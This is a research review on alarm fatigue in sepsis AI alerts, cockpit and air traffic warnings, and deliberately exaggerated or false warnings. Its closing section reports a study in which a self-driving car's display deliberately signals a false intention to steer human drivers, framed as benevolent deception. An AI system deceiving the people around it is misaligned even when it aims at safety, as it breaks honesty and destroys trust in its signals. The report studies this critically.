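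The Johns Hopkins data also contain some evidence of fatigue, as clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after a day with many alerts. But those who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one. Using the system may have built a habit, or some clinicians may have been keener on it from the start.

Albert Wu, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, credits the system's accuracy. In the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, he said that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right, and that "those false alarms undermine confidence." Accuracy probably helped, but other things differed too. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that at one of the hospitals, TREWS replaced a simple rule that produced a pop-up whenever a patient met a short list of criteria.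 The developers also met with clinicians at each hospital before turning the alerts on. Mirugwe mainly credits this sort of involvement, but grants that no single cause can explain the difference between TREWS and the Epic model.

### Whether prompt responses saved lives

After adjustment for other differences between patients, the first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when the alert was dismissed or not evaluated in that time. This gap partly reflects how soon doctors recognized sepsis, whatever prompted them, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the alerts sped up treatment. A doctor who thinks a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and would probably have ordered them without an alert.

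Deaths are a better test. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, those with a confirmation within three hours had an adjusted mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The confidence interval for the difference is 1.7 to 5.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confounding is a more likely explanation. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that an alert may sit unanswered for three hours because the team is short-staffed or overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team's patients may do worse with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for many differences among patients, but they did not randomly assign clinicians to answer quickly. The result therefore gives good reason to think that prompt responses help, but it is not a reliable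 estimate of how much.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can tune it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues found that when both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases in their four health systems, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, depending on the health system. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

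The table compares the three systems. Some of its figures are calculated from the published results: the shares of patients flagged by the two Epic versions, the first column's share of patients with sepsis, and the last two figures for TREWS.

| | Epic, first version | TREWS | Epic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had sepsis | about 7% | 2.1% | 1.8% to 6.4% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% | 60% |
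| All patients flagged | about 18% | 6.7% | about 5% to 19% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | about 25% | 13% to 26% |
| Patients to check per case found | about 8 | about 4 | about 4 to 8 |

The researchers defined sepsis differently and studied different hospitals, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, in two of the four health systems, the new Epic alerts proved true about as often as TREWS alerts. If clinicians answered TREWS mainly because it was accurate, they should answer the new Epic alerts almost as often in those two systems. Wong and colleagues didn't measure how clinicians responded, so we don't know whether they do.

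As in the Boston study, the burden is heavier when every alert is counted. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total but couldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### Recent evidence on acceptance

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report more on patients' outcomes than on whether clinicians accept the alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers nine studies of AI tools, four of them on sepsis. The tools alerted clinicians in very different roles, including remote monitoring nurses, emergency department nurses and attending physicians, so any reported acceptance rates would be hard to compare.

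Many doctors still seem to dislike the alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, published in January 2026, found that many trainees consider existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

Doctors also see sepsis alerts among many unrelated ones. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a system that used alerts to ask doctors to enroll heart failure patients in a trial. The system showed 1,191 of these alerts to 216 clinicians, who enrolled 23 of the 145 eligible patients. This low uptake is weak evidence about how doctors respond to sepsis alerts, because an invitation to join a trial is easier to dismiss than a warning of danger. But on days when doctors received one of the trial alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts. Doctors who get into the habit of dismissing those could dismiss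 even a very accurate sepsis alert.

A study in Korean hospitals shows how hard it is to link a better outcome to AI alerts. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* compared patients treated before and after hospitals introduced an AI system on their general wards at staggered times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7% of patients died with the system in use, compared with 9.8% under standard care, and the difference remained after adjustment. If the alerts saved lives by prompting staff to act, treatment should have come sooner, but among all admissions with alerts, staff escalated antibiotics only 2.6 hours earlier and critical care interventions about 16 hours earlier, and neither difference was statistically significant. The alerts may have helped in ways these two measures don't capture, or care may have improved for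 other reasons.

Lausanne University Hospital has tried using AI to supply dashboards instead of sending a stream of warnings to the bedside. Every six hours, its algorithm sorts patients into confirmed, possible and ruled-out sepsis, and the dashboards use the results to show staff how well each ward is treating sepsis. According to *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, deaths among patients flagged with sepsis fell on the wards that used the system but not on the control wards. Doctors on those wards also began recording sepsis more often. If they were testing for it more readily, the flagged group may have come to include milder cases, which would lower its death rate without saving anyone. The approach avoids much of the cry-wolf problem because a mistaken dashboard entry doesn't call a nurse away from another patient, but the dashboards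 can't call a nurse to an emergency either.

A randomized trial should soon show more clearly whether AI warnings help ward patients. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes the trial, in which four Korean hospitals switched from usual care to AI warnings in stages. Enrollment ran until March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027. They did not require wards to change how they work, so the trial will test what the warnings achieve when staff are free to ignore them.

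## Cockpit and air traffic control alerts

Pilots get far fewer alarms than nurses do, but they may have only seconds to respond to one. A terrain warning system compares an aircraft's position and height with a database of terrain and obstacles. If the aircraft is heading for the ground, the system gives an early alert and then a "hard" warning to pull up, after which the crew should climb immediately. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, explain that TCAS's designers assumed pilots would begin the maneuver within five seconds and continue it as long as the command stayed on the display.

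Air traffic controllers have similar alerts on their radar screens. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are getting too close, and a minimum safe altitude warning means an aircraft is too low. The controller then has to radio the crew, which takes some of the time left to act.

### Terrain warnings in British airliners

*Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007), a notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority to airlines, reported that false and nuisance terrain warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones. The agency worried that crews who heard many false or nuisance warnings might start to react more slowly.

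The counts in the notice give a lower ratio of 3.5 false or nuisance warnings for each genuine one. Flight data covering 37% of UK flights from April 2005 to March 2006 contained 54 hard warnings, of which 12 were genuine and 42 were false or nuisance warnings. The figure of seven combines the flight data with incident reports from crews, and the notice doesn't give the counts for those reports. The CAA suspected that crews had failed to report some warnings and misdescribed others, so the lower ratio is probably more reliable. It corresponds to a false alarm ratio of 78%, compared with about 88% for the higher one. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* repeated the figure of seven.

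The flight data also showed no sign of slower reactions. Crews responded to all 12 genuine warnings well within the expected time. But the sample is small, and even if crews were slow to respond to one genuine warning in six, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing 12 prompt responses.

Most pilots hear these warnings too rarely to get used to them the way nurses get used to monitors. The CAA estimated that UK aircraft would have about 26 hard warnings per million flights. At that rate, a pilot who made 500 flights a year would hear one about every 77 years.

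But false warnings can be common in particular places even when the average for the whole fleet is low. ATSB's *Ground proximity warning events on the Lockhart River Runway 12 RNAV (GNSS)* found that crews could get terrain warnings on this approach in Queensland, Australia, even when they were flying it correctly. It concluded that these warnings could condition crews to ignore them to finish the approach. A pilot who regularly flew that route might hear more false warnings in a month than most pilots hear in a career.

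Some procedures also gave crews a reason to hesitate by letting them check certain conditions before pulling up, so they could decide that the warning was a nuisance. Gurney (2006), writing for a Flight Safety Foundation group on this type of accident, found such problems in four of 12 events. The students in the simulated chemical plant had an image that was always accurate, but a crew close to the ground may be checking the warning against a wrong altimeter reading or a misleading view. The same error may have put them in danger in the first place.

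The CAA recommended simulator practice, which gives pilots experience of true warnings they would otherwise hardly ever get. In one exercise, the pilot flies toward high ground in clear weather and waits for the "pull up" warning before climbing. The pilot sees how late the warning comes and that an immediate climb still clears the terrain.

### Better databases and false satellite signals

Newer terrain systems have removed some causes of false warnings, but it is hard to say how many warnings this has prevented. Don Bateman, who created the system that about 95% of airlines used, told FlightGlobal that errors in the terrain and airport database caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings. His company, Honeywell, sent out corrections three times a year. If corrections had eliminated two-thirds of the 42 unwanted warnings in the UK data, 14 would have remained alongside the 12 genuine ones.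 That is a best case, because Bateman said the database was already fairly good in western Europe.

Honeywell also offered a software upgrade meant to reduce false alarms from GPS errors and extend the system's protection closer to the runway. Without the upgrade, protection stopped one nautical mile short. A Mexicana Airlines jet that lacked it clipped power lines 0.6 miles from a runway in Mexico, and the crew got no alert. All of this is the manufacturer's own account, and Bateman described remedies but did not report measurements of how much they reduced false warnings.

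Many of these improvements depended on GPS, which has since become less reliable near war zones. Armed forces broadcast false GPS signals to divert drones and missiles. This practice, called spoofing, also misleads airliners. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes an American Airlines captain who got an alert to pull up while flying a Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt) reports that such warnings have become more common, including around the Iran war. In late November 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, still listed false terrain alerts among the common symptoms of spoofing.

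A group of aviation specialists who studied GPS spoofing in 2024 considered its effect on terrain warnings the greatest safety concern. A summary from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and says that crews increasingly treat the risk as normal. The terrain warning system may keep malfunctioning after the GPS signal returns.

Spoofing can also suppress real warnings, according to IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation. A crew whose system has been spoofed therefore has good reason to distrust both the warnings it gives and the absence of a warning. A pilot at 32,000 feet can be sure that a terrain warning is false, but the danger is greater when a pilot hears one while descending toward mountains at night. The specialists feared that crews would respond less readily, but they based this concern on the number of false alerts crews were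 getting, not on measured reaction times.

### Disagreeing with a command

Pilots also choose not to follow alerts when they think they have better information. Pritchett and Hansman cite a 1993 survey by Ciemier and colleagues in which pilots said they had intentionally not followed 24.7% of TCAS commands. Some said they could see the other aircraft or had heard on the radio where it was going. The figure depends on what pilots remembered and were willing to admit, and it comes from the system's early years, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the current rate.

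Overruling a TCAS command is different from alarm fatigue, because the pilot has noticed the command, judged the situation and reached another conclusion. That conclusion can be right, since the pilot may have information that the system lacks. But TCAS chooses opposite maneuvers for the two aircraft, so a pilot who overrules a command to descend may stay in the path of a crew that is obeying a command to climb.

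Pritchett and Hansman studied pilots' disagreement with alerts in simulated landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where an aircraft on the other approach sometimes veered toward the pilot's. A modified version of TCAS gave commands to avoid it. Pilots departed from the commanded maneuver in about 40% of approaches, and in those cases the aircraft came too close more often. Some of that difference may have arisen because pilots disagreed more in difficult situations, where a near miss was more likely anyway.

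In a second experiment, participants had to spot the danger without automatic alerts. They used simple cues, such as how far the other aircraft had strayed toward them, which are not always reliable. For example, when two aircraft fly side by side at the same speed, one would have to maneuver violently to hit the other, because an aircraft that turns toward its neighbor usually falls behind it. Yet they look as if they could easily collide. An alerting system that calculates both paths may therefore give no alert when the pilot is worried, or give one when the pilot sees no problem.

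In a third experiment, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) tested whether showing the system's reasoning would help. They recruited 12 people, none of them airline crew and three with no flying experience. Each completed 36 simulated approaches and indicated when the other aircraft was becoming a threat. Some runs had alerts based on a simple rule about a forbidden zone between the two approach paths. Others used a more accurate but less intuitive rule developed at MIT. Some displays showed the boundary that would trigger an alert.

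Without alerts, participants reacted closer to the time set by whichever rule they could see. When alerts followed the simple rule, showing either boundary brought participants' reactions significantly closer to the alerts. Participants reacted fastest to the MIT alerts when the display showed the MIT boundary, but reaction times varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. The evidence is therefore weakest for the more accurate rule, which pilots would most need help understanding.

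False alarms are only one of the reasons Pritchett and Hansman give for pilots checking a system's commands. Pilots may also fear that the system will miss something, or they may trust their own judgment more. Because emergencies are rare, pilots seldom see the system succeed. Checking takes time even when the pilot ends up agreeing, so the share of commands that pilots reject understates how often they hesitate.

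Reducing false alarms would do little to help a pilot who disagrees with a correct command. Showing the reason for the command may help more, as visible causes helped the drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator. Pritchett and Hansman also considered making commands mandatory, but objected that this would waste the pilot's judgment, that pilots might not accept it, and that pilots would react more slowly.

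### Conflict alerts at five US centers

Air traffic control provides the clearest case of people working with many false alerts and still responding to the true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar and alert records to examine 495 conflict alerts at US centers that handle aircraft between airports. They compared each alert with the aircraft's paths and with what the controller did. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centers. (The conference version, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describes five facilities and gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts and 47%.)

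Controllers at the centers with the most false alerts neither missed more true alerts nor took longer to respond, so false alerts don't appear to have caused a cry-wolf effect. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Aircraft there were also no more likely to come closer together than the rules allow. Unlike many of Bliss's students, the controllers weren't probability matching, which would have meant ignoring true and false alerts alike.

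Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which suggests that the alert was mainly a backup for work they were already doing. They are trained and required to follow every aircraft and predict where it will be in the next few minutes. They can also judge a conflict from the radar picture, without the alert. Students in the laboratory who could not check their alarms had no similar source of information.

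That protection was limited when the aircraft's paths made a conflict hard to visualize. In those cases, controllers relied more on the alert system and also complied with it less. Alerts could be most useful for these conflicts, because the controller is less likely to have anticipated them. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change, except perhaps to help with these cases.

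The finding also rests on only five centers, too few to rule out a small effect. Even the worst center's alerts were true 42% of the time, much more often than most sepsis alerts or tornado warnings.

Other counts suggest that controllers get more unhelpful alerts than the figure of 45% implies. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used how long alerts lasted, and whether and when controllers responded, to estimate how many were unnecessary. This estimate includes nuisance alerts as well as false ones, and it could also count a true alert as unnecessary if the controller wrongly ignored it. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li), three experienced controllers reviewed every conflict alert from January to November 2023 in a region of West African airspace.

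| Study | Alert and setting | False or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Conflict alerts, between airports | 45% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Conflict alerts, between airports | 62% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Conflict alerts, near airports | 44% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Low-altitude warnings, between airports | 91% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Low-altitude warnings, near airports | 61% |
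| Diack and colleagues | Conflict alerts, West Africa | 99.4% |

Only 2 of the 315 West African alerts were valid. The paper gives the false share as 99.99%, but its counts work out to 99.4%. In 229 cases, the system displayed a single aircraft twice and warned of a collision between the duplicates. Most of the other alerts involved two aircraft that were safely apart.

Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analyzed these alerts before acknowledging them, while 27% said they simply suppressed them. Nearly three-quarters also said the false alerts added to their workload. No incident resulted, perhaps because the controllers had other alerts that worked well and warned them of conflicts earlier. But there were only two valid alerts in 11 months, too few to show how reliably controllers would respond to a real emergency.

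### Two collisions near airports

Controllers near airports have less time, and two accidents suggest that frequent alerts can cause problems there. In July 2022, two small aircraft collided at North Las Vegas Airport, killing all four people aboard. One pilot had lined up with the wrong runway, and the controller had warned neither pilot. The controller did not recall hearing a conflict alert and described the alerts as "white noise" because they sounded so often, according to AVweb's *NTSB Final Report In On Fatal 2022 North Las Vegas Collision*.

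This sounds like alarm fatigue, but the evidence is one controller's account after an accident. He had also worked an estimated 300 hours of overtime that year and said he was tired that day. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, blamed the accident on the pilot's error, the controller's mistakes and short staffing.

In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, includes the finding that conflict alerts were common at the airport and that "desensitization" was a concern. It also notes that the alert did not vary with the severity of the conflict. Investigators proposed clearer signals of severity.

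The controller did not ignore the alert, however. It first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to another NTSB (2026) presentation. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. He then told them to pass behind it, but the crew did not receive part of that instruction because someone in the helicopter had briefly pressed a microphone button. The crew said they had the airliner in sight and would keep clear of it, and he agreed.

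Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that the controller should have told each crew where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it. The NTSB concluded that either crew could then have acted in time. It attributed his weaker response to his workload of 12 aircraft and to his expectation that the helicopter would stay clear, because helicopter pilots who promised to do so nearly always had.

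Frequent alerts may have reinforced that expectation. If earlier conflict alerts usually involved helicopters whose pilots could see the other aircraft, a quick question would normally have been enough. This is a guess, since investigators called desensitization a concern but did not show that it affected the controller's actions. Still, the case shows why response time is an incomplete measure of compliance, since someone can respond to an alert within seconds and still treat it as routine.

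### Silencing the warning on Guam

An organization can also respond to false alarms by turning off the warning. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its night approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Boeing 747-300*. The radar facility on Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning that should have alerted a controller, but investigators found that the FAA had disabled it across nearly all of the airspace to stop nuisance alerts.

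According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared software settings in March 1993 that limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. The ring contained less than 4% of the area the system had covered. Local, regional and technical staff reportedly agreed to use the settings until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. That July, inspectors noted that the warning was inhibited but did not require a correction, and the next version of the software kept the same settings.

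FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) lists the investigation's conclusions. A working system would have sounded an alert about 64 seconds before the crash, which the NTSB judged was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to climb. The NTSB named the system's inhibition as a contributing factor, but the probable cause was the crew's conduct of the approach, including the captain's failure to brief it properly and his colleagues' failure to monitor him effectively. The captain had also failed to react properly to an altitude callout in the cockpit and to the first officer's call to abandon the landing, so a radio warning might not have been enough either.

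Nuisance alarms were a real problem for the staff on Guam. Even after the FAA adjusted the system and restored it within 17 days of the crash, it produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have heard around 16,000 in the two and a half years that the warning was off. Checking each one for 30 seconds would have taken about 140 hours, which is little time for a chance to save 228 people. But a controller might well have ignored one true alarm among thousands of false ones.

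The quick repair suggests that the FAA could have reduced the false alarms all along without losing the warning. Controllers notice nuisance alarms every day and complain about them. The temporary fix may have lasted so long because disabling the warning stopped those complaints, which removed the pressure to find a better solution. In test flights at its other sites, the FAA found another area, at Florence, South Carolina, where someone had inhibited the warning without the agency's knowledge.

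In many aircraft, pilots can also silence terrain alerts with a switch, which is useful at airports where the system gives false ones. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the FAA warned against using the switch routinely after investigators found that inhibiting or ignoring warnings, combined with worsening weather and lost visibility, had caused some crashes.

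Spoofing has given crews a better reason to use the switch. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises them to turn off the system's forward-looking terrain alerts at cruising altitude if their airline's procedures allow it. This is much safer than what happened on Guam, because the crew knows the alerts are off and there is no terrain to hit at that height. The risk returns if they forget to turn the alerts back on before descending, or if they turn them on while the system still has the wrong position.

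## Warnings that mislead people for their own good

The staff on Guam dealt with false alarms by turning the warning off. A designer who expects people to ignore a warning can instead make it more alarming or more credible than the evidence justifies. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) argued that researchers had concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and overlooked designs that mislead people to good effect. It defines benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer."

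An exaggerated warning may protect the person who receives it, but it also protects whoever issued it, such as an AI system's developer, from blame for a missed danger. The exaggeration can be both kind and self-serving, and the person deceived can't tell which motive was stronger.

A warning can mislead by exaggerating the danger, as an inflated sepsis score does. Designers can also overstate how often warnings prove true, even when the warnings themselves don't exaggerate the danger. Or someone can stage a fake threat to keep people alert or to see how they respond.

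### Exaggerating the chance of rain

Exaggeration is easy to measure in rain forecasts because each one gives a percentage and rain gauges record whether it rained. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. More than a quarter of The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain, but it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions.

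Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance of rain was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, when the figures were 26% and 18%. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate. The exaggeration was concentrated at the low end, where people given an honest forecast would have expected a dry day.

This kind of exaggeration can lead people to waste money on precautions. Suppose someone's precautions are worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 10%. That person will act on a 20% forecast, but if the true chance is 5.5%, they spend about $1.80 on precautions for every dollar of damage they prevent. People whose precautions are very cheap or very expensive lose nothing, since they would make the same choice either way.

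Forecasters might inflate low chances of rain out of kindness or to protect themselves. LeClerc found in the research on small risks that some people treat a low probability as zero, so a forecast of 20% instead of 5% might get them to carry an umbrella. Inflating the chance also protects the forecaster, because a family caught in the rain at a picnic will blame the forecast, while a family that carried umbrellas for nothing will hardly notice. The broadcaster gets fewer complaints, and the viewers take the extra precautions. Since either motive would lead to inflated forecasts, we can't tell from rainfall records which one is responsible.

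The forecasters may have had no such motive. Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from their software. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the percentages to match. It classed any chance up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all of those percentages as nearly equivalent.

The longer-range forecasts also make a deliberate policy less likely. The Channel's staff rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead. Yet the eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points on average, as much as the same-day forecasts, while the seven-day forecasts slightly understated it. A policy of protecting viewers or the Channel is unlikely to have produced opposite errors in the seven-day and eight-day forecasts.

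The exaggeration also seems to have varied. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) uses almost 13 million forecasts collected from three providers between 2008 and 2010. In six southeastern states, rain followed about 17% of The Weather Channel's forecasts of a 20% chance of rain. That figure combines forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so it doesn't show that the same-day forecasts had improved.

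The rain forecasts are therefore good evidence of exaggeration but poor evidence of deception, which requires intent. They also don't show how people responded. The closest evidence for that is a game run by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, in which inflated odds made people slightly less willing to pay for protection later.

### Overstating how reliable an alarm is

A designer can exaggerate the system's record instead of changing individual warnings. In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller told participants that false alarms would be rarer than they were, and participants responded to more of the alarms.

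Probability matching would predict this. In the earlier example, 20 of 80 alarms are true, a response costs $1, and a missed danger costs $10. People who know the true share and match it respond to 20 alarms at random and lose $170. If the designer convinces them that 75% of the alarms are true, they respond to 60, miss 5 real dangers instead of 15, and lose $110.

The lie saves $60 in this case, but people who knew the truth and answered every alarm would lose only $80. The lie can also do harm when a missed danger costs little. If each miss cost $2, convincing people that 75% of the alarms were true would raise their losses from $50 to $70. A designer therefore has to know what misses and responses cost the people being deceived, and those costs can differ between people.

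The lie helps only while people believe it. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a report for the farm machinery company Deere, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) examined how easily a description can change people's expectations. They first asked 53 students how often automated systems work as intended, and the average answer was just under 90%. The students then read about a warehouse management system. One version described the company's history, the technology, the testing and the expected performance favorably, and the other described them unfavorably. Students who read the favorable version expected the system to work 95% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read the unfavorable one.

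The favorable description raised expectations by only about 5 percentage points, while the unfavorable one lowered them by about 16. Exaggeration can't do much to raise the expectations of people who already expect nearly perfect performance. A designer might be able to raise expectations more for an alarm that people already distrust, but those people have also seen its record.

In later experiments, Mayer and colleagues gave people different descriptions of equally reliable warning systems. The descriptions changed how much people depended on the system, and the effect lasted through some early successes and failures. It disappeared with more experience, as people came to rely on what they had seen the alarms do.

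They also describe an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which an automated aid helped people look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When the aid was right 70% of the time, participants initially followed it more if the researchers had called it an expert rather than a novice. After seeing its mistakes, they followed the "expert" less. When the aid was right 90% of the time, the label made no difference.

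In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers ran two longer experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Their aid was right 75% of the time, but they told some participants it was right 90% of the time and others 60%. Participants believed these figures at first. After the first day, those given the high figure estimated the aid's reliability about correctly. Those given the low figure still underestimated it at the end of both experiments.

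The false figures had little effect on how much people used the aid. This conflicts with Bliss, Dunn and Fuller's result less than it seems to, because an inflated claim could raise responses at first and stop mattering once people had seen enough alarms. Overstating an alarm's reliability therefore seems to gain only a few hours or days of extra compliance.

The belief could last much longer where alarms are rare. Participants in these experiments got frequent evidence about the aid, while people who hear only a few tornado warnings a year might take a long time to notice that an agency had inflated its record. But the agency would also have little cry-wolf effect to correct, because people who can't track the false alarm ratio probably don't react strongly to it.

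Inflated claims can also make people too quick to assume that nothing is wrong when an alarm is silent. Mayer and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Chappell in which some participants practiced with a flawless system, then switched to one that was right 90% of the time. They were less likely to notice its first failures than people who had never used it. In another experiment they cite, after a traffic display made errors, pilots who had heard it was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who hadn't. An honest description may therefore protect trust better than a flattering one, because it prepares people for mistakes.

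### Fictional threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security has used staged threats for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing X-ray machines that would show screeners fictional weapons at random during their shifts, which the FAA hoped would make them more diligent. Many countries now require this practice, known as threat image projection.

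The software merges an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a real passenger's bag, which the screener has to check for threats. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message appears if the screener catches the fictional threat or fails to report it in time. If the screener reports a threat when the software has not inserted one, a message explains this, so the screener knows that the suspicious object is really in the bag.

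Screeners know that some images are fictional, but not which ones. They may believe for a few seconds that a particular bag contains a gun, but nobody misleads them about how the system works.

The practice is meant to help people notice rare dangers, because people who search for something they almost never find become more likely to miss it when it appears. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether known targets could help. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In another set, the researchers added 50 images with feedback. For half of the students, these were scattered throughout the task and all contained a T. For the rest, they came in one block and half contained a T.

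Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added these images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Scattering the extra images worked about as well as presenting them together. Adding the scattered images raised the share of images containing a T from 10% to 25%. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback alone.

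This differs from an inflated rain forecast, because targets really were more common on the screen. Students could judge accurately how often they would see a T and still search more carefully for the real ones. Telling screeners that most of the guns are fictional doesn't necessarily undo this effect, because they still have a good reason to look for guns.

Becker and colleagues also found that when students searched for two letters, the benefit was greatest for the letter that appeared most often in the added images. Eye tracking suggested that students were paying more attention to shapes that resembled that letter, not inspecting more of the display. Fictional guns may therefore do little to help a screener find an unfamiliar kind of bomb. The size of the benefit at a real checkpoint is also uncertain, because the students were looking for simple letters.

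Fictional threats also have to look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would hide them. These problems were much more common when the software placed a threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

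Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. If they recognized some of the images by their flaws, that figure overstates how well they would detect real weapons. European airports use these scores to decide who needs more training, so screeners have a reason to learn what the fictional images look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the practice still serves its purpose, because screeners considered about two-thirds of the images realistic.

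Fictional threats also avoid much of the harm of an ordinary false alarm. Answering a false sepsis alert wastes a nurse's time and discourages the nurse from responding to later alerts, and the nurse may never learn for certain that the alert was false. A screener who reports a fictional gun has done the job correctly and is told so immediately, which encourages the screener to keep reporting threats.

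### Self-driving cars that signal a false intention

In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) considered letting self-driving cars deceive other drivers through an external human-machine interface (EHMI), a display that shows what the car intends to do. In their scenario, a human driver wants to turn left across the path of a self-driving car that is going straight. If both hesitate, they waste time, and if both go, they may crash.

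Liu and colleagues modeled this as a signaling game, in which one player sends a message and the other decides how to act on it:

1. The self-driving car works out which vehicle should go first, aiming for the best combined safety and comfort.
2. It displays a message that it will either go first or yield. The message may be true or false.
3. The human driver believes the message and chooses whether to turn or wait.
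4. The self-driving car carries out its real plan.

A deception succeeds if the human driver still does what the car's plan requires. Suppose the car plans to go first but signals that it will yield. A driver who prefers to wait anyway will expect the car to arrive later and will brake harder to stay behind it. The car doesn't slow down, which leaves more time between the two vehicles. Deception can also work when the car plans to yield but signals that it will go first, because a driver who is determined to turn will accelerate to get clear sooner.

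The researchers used video of 484 left turns at a Shanghai intersection to estimate how drivers weigh these choices. In their model, deception improved safety in 40 of these cases (8.3%). The car went first in 28 of them and the human driver in 12. Among encounters where the two vehicles would have passed the crossing point less than three seconds apart, deception widened the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the human did.

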